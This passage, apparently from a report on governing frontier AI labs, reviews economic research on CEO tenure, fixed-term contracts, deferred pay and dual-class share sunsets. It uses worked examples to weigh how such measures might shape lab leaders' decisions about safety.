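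The nuclear industry's partial answer is a separate accrediting board, which INPO supports but does not control, that decides whether plants train their staff properly. It meets in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities, and can withdraw a plant's accreditation. An AI standards body could likewise keep lab representatives in the minority. Anthropic has also suggested assigning assessors to labs at random, which would stop a lab from choosing a lenient one. Under the Accord, each company will choose its own auditor by the end of December.

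## What studies of company heads show about tenure

The cases described so far come from about a dozen organisations, each of them unusual. Economists have also studied thousands of ordinary chief executives, which makes it easier to separate the effects of tenure from the character of one founder or one board. Most of these studies measure what happened to shareholders. None covers frontier AI labs, which are too few and too new for this kind of statistical study.

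### How company value changes with tenure

Economists often measure how highly investors value a company by its Tobin's Q, which is roughly its market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. In *CEO tenure and firm value*, Brochet, Limbach and colleagues (2019) tracked the Q of 1,782 American companies in the S&P 1500 share index between 1998 and 2011, excluding banks and utilities. They compared each company with itself in different years and adjusted for size, growth, research spending and much else.

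Value rose for about the first decade of a chief executive's tenure and then fell. In their main estimate, a leader who has served *T* years changes Q, compared with a new leader, by

0.0146*T* − 0.0006*T*²

The curve peaks at *T* = 0.0146 / (2 × 0.0006), or 12.2 years. By then Q is about 0.09 higher, a gain of roughly 5% for the average company. The curve is very flat near the peak. By the same formula, staying four more years lowers the company's value by about half a percent, and the whole gain disappears only after about 24 years. This is a weak argument for replacing a company head in year 12 instead of year 16, but a better one for replacing one after 25 years.

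The peak also moves a good deal with the kind of company and leader.

| Group | Year in which value peaked |
|---|---|
| All companies | 12.2 |
| Fast-changing industries | 8.6 |
| Slower-changing industries | 13.8 |
| Industries with high research spending | 10.3 |
| Other industries | 15.0 |
| Companies that state law protects from takeovers | 11.8 |
| Companies more exposed to takeovers | 14.3 |
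| Chief executives promoted from inside, including founders | 11.3 |
| Chief executives hired from outside | No clear peak |

Frontier labs change quickly, spend heavily on research and are run by their founders, and several could not be taken over without the founder's agreement. All of these features are associated with an earlier peak. Altman would reach 8.6 years of tenure in late 2027 and Amodei in the second half of 2029, while Hassabis and Zuckerberg passed that point long ago.

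Brochet and colleagues explain the curve by three things that happen together. Leaders learn the job. Boards reward successful leaders with more power, which makes them harder to replace. The industry also changes, and the company may come to need skills its leader doesn't have. In the study's data, 38% of the average company's directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office.

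The estimates are too imprecise to base a limit on. According to Limbach's *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, a later version of the study found that firm value peaked at about 14 years of tenure on average. That version covered 1992 to 2017 and used a measure of value that counts research and other intangible assets. India's 12-year limit for bank founders is close to these averages, but the 2019 version left banks out. The researchers oppose a fixed limit for every company because the best length of tenure varies so much and many chief executives leave before their peak.

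Their findings on accounts may matter more to a lab's overseers than the peak does. Companies reported smoother profits the longer a chief executive had served, and were more likely to have to correct their accounts for the early and late years of a tenure. Brochet and colleagues suspect that some leaders use the accounts to hide their declining contribution. If so, the longer a board has known its chief executive, the more it needs sources of information that bypass that person, even though it probably feels less need for them.

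The pattern seems similar for overseers. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that as directors' average tenure increased, company value and profits first rose and then fell, as did the quality of decisions on acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay. Directors take time to learn, so one-year terms like those of Anthropic's trustees look too short unless the trustees routinely renew them, but unlimited renewal could keep trustees in place after their performance starts to decline.

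### Share prices after sudden deaths

Boards usually decide when a leader leaves, often because of the company's performance, so ordinary departures make a poor natural experiment. The timing of sudden deaths is closer to random. Brochet and colleagues studied 260 sudden deaths from between 1950 and 2012, excluding murders, suicides and overdoses, and measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market over the three days around the news.

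Shares fell by 1.3% on average when the chief executive who died had served ten years or less, and rose by 0.7% when the tenure had been longer. They fell by 1.6% after deaths among the shortest-serving third and rose by 1.4% after deaths among the longest-serving third. Investors apparently thought that many long-serving leaders were worth less than whoever would replace them.

These are investors' guesses over three days, and they may have been wrong. Shares might also rise because a death makes a takeover easier, regardless of the leader's abilities. The pattern remained after adjustments for age, founder status and the company's finances, but the fullest set of adjustments reduced the sample to 101 deaths.

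### Selection and the record of founders

Simple comparisons of long-serving and new leaders can mislead, because good leaders tend to last longer. Suppose 100 companies each appoint a chief executive, 50 of them strong and 50 weak. A company has a Q of 3 under a strong leader and 1 under a weak one, so the average is 2. If boards dismiss 40 of the weak leaders within five years, the average for the 60 companies that kept their leaders is about 2.7. Long tenure then appears to raise Q, even though no leader has improved.

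Brochet and colleagues found that 22% of the chief executives in their data left within their first three years. The curve remained when they dropped each leader's first two years, and when they separately compared the same leader at different points in one tenure. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, if larger companies hire away the best leaders and leave the mediocre ones in place.

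Selection is an even larger problem in research on founders. In 2009 the finance professor Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that an investor who had bought shares in large American companies still led by their founders would have beaten comparable investments by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002. The advantage was 4.4% a year after adjusting for differences between the companies. But founders who still run their companies once they are large have already survived many chances to fail, and the period included the internet boom. In the tenure study, Q was about 0.42 higher when the founder was in charge, nearly five times the gain at the peak of an average tenure. That study compared the same company under its founder and under later heads, but the company itself may have changed over that time in ways the adjustments missed.

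In 2017, Noam Wasserman found the opposite in a sample of 6,130 young American companies. Founders could keep control of the board, the chief executive's job, or both, and each additional level of control was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. The cause is again uncertain, because investors may have demanded control of the most promising companies and left founders in charge of the rest.

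Michael Ewens and Matt Marx came closest to separating the effect of replacing a founder from the effect of the troubles that may prompt it, in a 2018 study of start-ups backed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse, as one would expect if investors replace founders when companies are struggling. Ewens and Marx then used changes in state laws on non-compete clauses, which limit where managers can work next and so affect how easily start-ups can hire an outside manager. On that comparison, replacing a founder improved performance.

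These findings are compatible, since many start-ups gain from replacing a founder, while the few founders who go on to run large public companies are unusually good at it. As builders of companies, the leaders of frontier labs belong to the second group, but that group built its record by selling software and other products to willing customers. Ewens and Marx's result also depended on a supply of outside managers, which AI labs mostly lack.

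### Contracts with an end date

Fixed terms are already common at American companies, usually through private employment contracts. Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, collected 3,954 contracts signed between 1992 and 2008. The most common length was three years, and the average fell from about 3.8 years in 1995 to 2.8 in 2008.

A fixed-term contract works mainly by setting how much a company owes its head for an early dismissal. John Mack signed for five years at Morgan Stanley in 2005, and the bank would have owed him more than $182 million if it had dismissed him without cause in 2006. By 2009 the cost would have fallen to about $45 million at the same rate of pay. Across the sample, each year closer to the end date made a departure 21% more likely, so a 10% chance would become about 12%.

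Xu now publishes as Groen-Xu. *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Cziraki and Groen-Xu, 2019), the later version of this work, adds that departures depend more on performance when a contract is about to expire. The average board seems to review its CEO more closely at that point, although Volkswagen's supervisors were ready to extend Martin Winterkorn's contract with very little idea of what was wrong.

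Cziraki and Xu also found evidence against the fear that leaders near the end of a term will take reckless risks. When the chance that a leader would leave rose by a typical amount, the daily volatility of the company's share price fell by about 6% of its usual level, mainly because the company invested less. They looked for signs that leaders gambled to save their jobs and found none.

This evidence offers AI labs only limited reassurance. Most of these leaders could hope for renewal, so they still had a reason to behave well. Companies also choose the length of their contracts. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each contract's length from the previous one, but differences between the companies may still affect the results. Most importantly, a company can have a steady share price and a dangerous product. A leader who cut investment might also cut safety research.

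Longer contracts have both costs and benefits. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* used differences between states' courts to isolate the effect of contract length across 3,717 contracts. Leaders with longer contracts invested more, while those with shorter contracts made fewer but better acquisitions. In *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* (2015), Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu estimate that an extra year of contract leads to higher-quality innovation. They support this with evidence from rules that limit contract length, and find that leaders with more time ahead of them put more resources into exploratory research.

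A change of leader can help innovation too. In *New Dogs New Tricks*, Bereskin and Hsu (2011) used data from 1993 to 2005 and found that companies produced more patents, and more frequently cited ones, in the three and five years after a new chief executive arrived. Chief executives promoted from within did better than outsiders. Boards may have changed leaders just when they wanted a new research strategy, so the new leader may not account for all of the improvement. The contract studies and this one give some support to a fairly long and secure term, after which the leader actually leaves. A series of short renewable contracts gives a leader less security and doesn't guarantee that the company will get a new leader.

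Glaeser found in *Investing in Innovation and CEO Termination* that companies that gained from new research tax credits invested more in innovation and dismissed their chief executives less often. They appear to have committed themselves to fewer dismissals by making their boards less independent, which would worry anyone who wants independent oversight. A lab that wants its leader to pursue projects lasting many years could instead offer a protected term and leave the board as independent as before.

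### The last-period problem

Having to live with the results of their decisions restrains leaders who expect to stay or hope to be reappointed. This restraint weakens as a certain departure approaches, which economists call the last-period problem. A renewable term reduces the problem, but a term limit that nobody can waive makes it worse because good behaviour can no longer earn another term.

Some American states bar governors from seeking re-election after a set number of terms. In 1995 Timothy Besley and Anne Case compared governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who couldn't. State taxes and spending tended to be higher under governors in their last permitted term. This shows that a final term changes behaviour, though some voters may have liked the extra spending. Governors can still run for another office later, and departing lab leaders can start another company,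 so both still have some reason for restraint.

One worry about company heads is that some of the damage they do may become visible only after they leave. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, model a chief executive who can improve measured results at the company's expense, and they assume that the harm takes time to show. The best contract in the model defers pay, yet the executive still manipulates results more in the final years.

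Evidence from companies is mixed. Cho and Kim (2017), in *Horizon Problem and Firm Innovation*, followed 681 American companies for ten years and found fewer breakthrough innovations where the chief executive was close to retirement age. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, describe a U-shaped pattern in which innovation declines as retirement approaches, then picks up as leaders start to think about their legacy. Age is an imperfect stand-in for a formal end date. A departing lab leader who wants to be remembered could also either insist on careful testing or rush out a historic model.

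Suppose a safety measure costs a lab 10 now and saves it 4 a year in years three to eight, for instance by preventing outages and lawsuits. The lab saves 24 in total, a net gain of 14. Later money is worth less, but the measure still pays for itself at any discount rate below about 18% a year.

| Years that count towards the leader's record | Savings by then | Savings minus cost | Leader's choice |
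|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −10 | Reject |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | Reject |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | Accept |
| 8 | 24 | +14 | Accept |

A leader who cared only about their own record would reject the measure at the start of a four-year term but narrowly accept it at the start of a five-year term. Even with a five-year term, the same leader would reject it if it came up in year three, with two years left. Lengthening the term therefore helps only with decisions that come up early in the term.

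Deferred pay can give the leader a reason to adopt the measure without changing the term. Suppose the board ties a share *s* of the leader's bonus to the result after eight years and the rest to the result after two, and pays the eight-year part even if the leader has left. The leader then gains from adopting the measure when 14*s* is greater than 10(1 − *s*), so *s* must be more than 10/24, or about 42%. If the leader sees only a 70% chance that a future board will honour the promise, just over half of the bonus must depend on the eight-year result.

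The timing of pay seems to affect what leaders do. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, linked cuts in companies' investment to the approach of the date on which the chief executive's shares vest, or become fully the executive's own. Boards had mostly set those dates several years earlier, so investment opportunities at the time are unlikely to explain the cuts. A lab that let all its leader's shares vest at the end of the term would make the last period worse.

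A review can also give a leader credit for future benefits. If independent assessors estimated in year two what the measure was likely to save, and the board credited the leader with at least 10 of the expected 24, adopting it would no longer hurt the leader's record. This would require the board to trust the assessors and the leader to expect that trust.

Both remedies work less well for rare disasters. Suppose the saving of 4 a year is a 1% chance each year of avoiding a loss of 400. Even if the lab did nothing, there would be about a 94% chance of those six years passing without an accident. A leader who skipped the measure would then look 10 better off at the eight-year review and would collect the larger bonus. If the accident did happen, the bonus could fall only to zero, however large the loss. The board would need to look at how the leader made the decision as well as its outcome,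 as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for their independent supervisor.

Fear of dismissal also gives a leader a reason to hide bad news. In Vladimirov's *Contract Length and Severance Pay*, a manager can avoid replacement by making results look better than they are or by concealing what only an insider would know. A longer contract with severance pay makes dismissal more expensive but reduces that temptation. A lab might reasonably accept the expense if it wants its chief executive to report an alarming test result at once. It should also cancel the severance pay of anyone who concealed such a result, since otherwise the leader would be protected whether or not they were candid.

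### Shareholder value and public safety

In the worked example, the lab received all the savings. Suppose instead that it receives only 1 of the 4 each year, and the other 3 go to people outside the company who would otherwise have suffered the harm. Over eight years the lab saves 6 and pays 10. Even a leader who fully weighed the company's long-term interests would reject the measure, although it saves 24 in total. Longer terms or deferred shares would not change this, because most of the savings would still go to people outside the company.

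Results on Tobin's Q or share returns therefore can't be used to determine when a lab's leader becomes a danger to the public. A company's value might rise because it skipped an expensive precaution. Share prices also barely reflect the worst outcomes, since an investor who correctly predicted a catastrophe on that scale would be unlikely to benefit from it. Safety might peak at 5 or 20 years of tenure rather than 12, or it might not peak at all.

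Some of the mechanisms behind these results probably apply to AI labs too. A leader whom nobody can remove is as hard to overrule about a dangerous model as about a bad acquisition. A leader who has learned to control what directors see can do so with test results as well as profits. The size of these effects on safety is unknown.

Leaders' incentives seem to affect harm to the public where researchers can measure it directly. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that after companies tied executive pay to social and environmental criteria, they took a longer view, produced more patents for green technology and released fewer toxic emissions. Companies already planning to clean up may have been more willing to adopt these contracts, so the effect of the contracts themselves is hard to measure. Regulators also had emissions data to check. A lab could tie pay to finishing safety reviews on time,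 but a bonus for having few incidents would reward staff for not reporting them.

### Expiry dates for founders' votes

A fixed term does little to limit a founder who keeps extra votes after it ends, so some scholars want those votes to expire too. Corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel proposed a "sunset" vote a set number of years after a company goes public. Shareholders without a stake in the founder's control would decide whether to keep the unequal voting rights. If they refused, every share would carry one vote.

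The best evidence for choosing a date comes from *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022). It compares 563 American companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies in the same industry. Each pair had similar size and profitability and listed within two years of each other. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium faded over the next few years and became a discount after seven to nine years.

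The premium was larger at companies where a founder still held a senior post, mostly because of those with relatively young founders. That fits the argument that extra votes protect a founder with an unusual plan until the company has carried it out. The later discount fits an argument about the gap between a founder's votes and their share of the profits. This gap tends to widen over time, and companies where it widened lost value relatively sharply. Anthropic's Class F share separates votes from profits about as far as possible, since it carries a majority of general votes and no claim on profits.

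Founders rarely give up such votes by choice. Only about 20% of the dual-class companies had merged their share classes within ten years of listing. This is because a founder gets only part of any resulting increase in the company's value. Suppose equal votes would add $20 billion to a company's value and the founder owns 10% of it. The founder would gain $2 billion, and would refuse if control were worth more to them. After selling half of those shares, the founder would gain only $1 billion from the same change, and so would have less reason to give up control even as outside shareholders had more reason to want it. Cremers and colleagues therefore lean towards a compulsory vote after seven years.

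There are good reasons to doubt the exact date. In two of the study's three further checks, the discount appeared only after nine years or more. Companies already in high demand among investors may have been the ones able to insist on unequal votes, in which case their high value would probably have faded anyway. The later figures also cover only companies that survived that long. Among companies with data on founders, 44% of those with a founder in a senior post at listing lasted at least eight years, compared with 34% of the rest. A vote on a known date also creates its own last-period problem, because a founder who wants to win it has a strong incentive to push up the share price in the year before.

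For an AI lab, it matters more who gains power when the founder's votes expire. At Meta, a seven-year rule would have led to a vote in 2019 and given ordinary shareholders control of the whole board. They might have used it to restrain Zuckerberg, or to demand faster releases. At Anthropic, the same rule would take effect in 2033 and let ordinary shareholders choose three directors, while the trust kept its four. Such a rule is much safer for the public if another body already has firm powers over safety before the vote.
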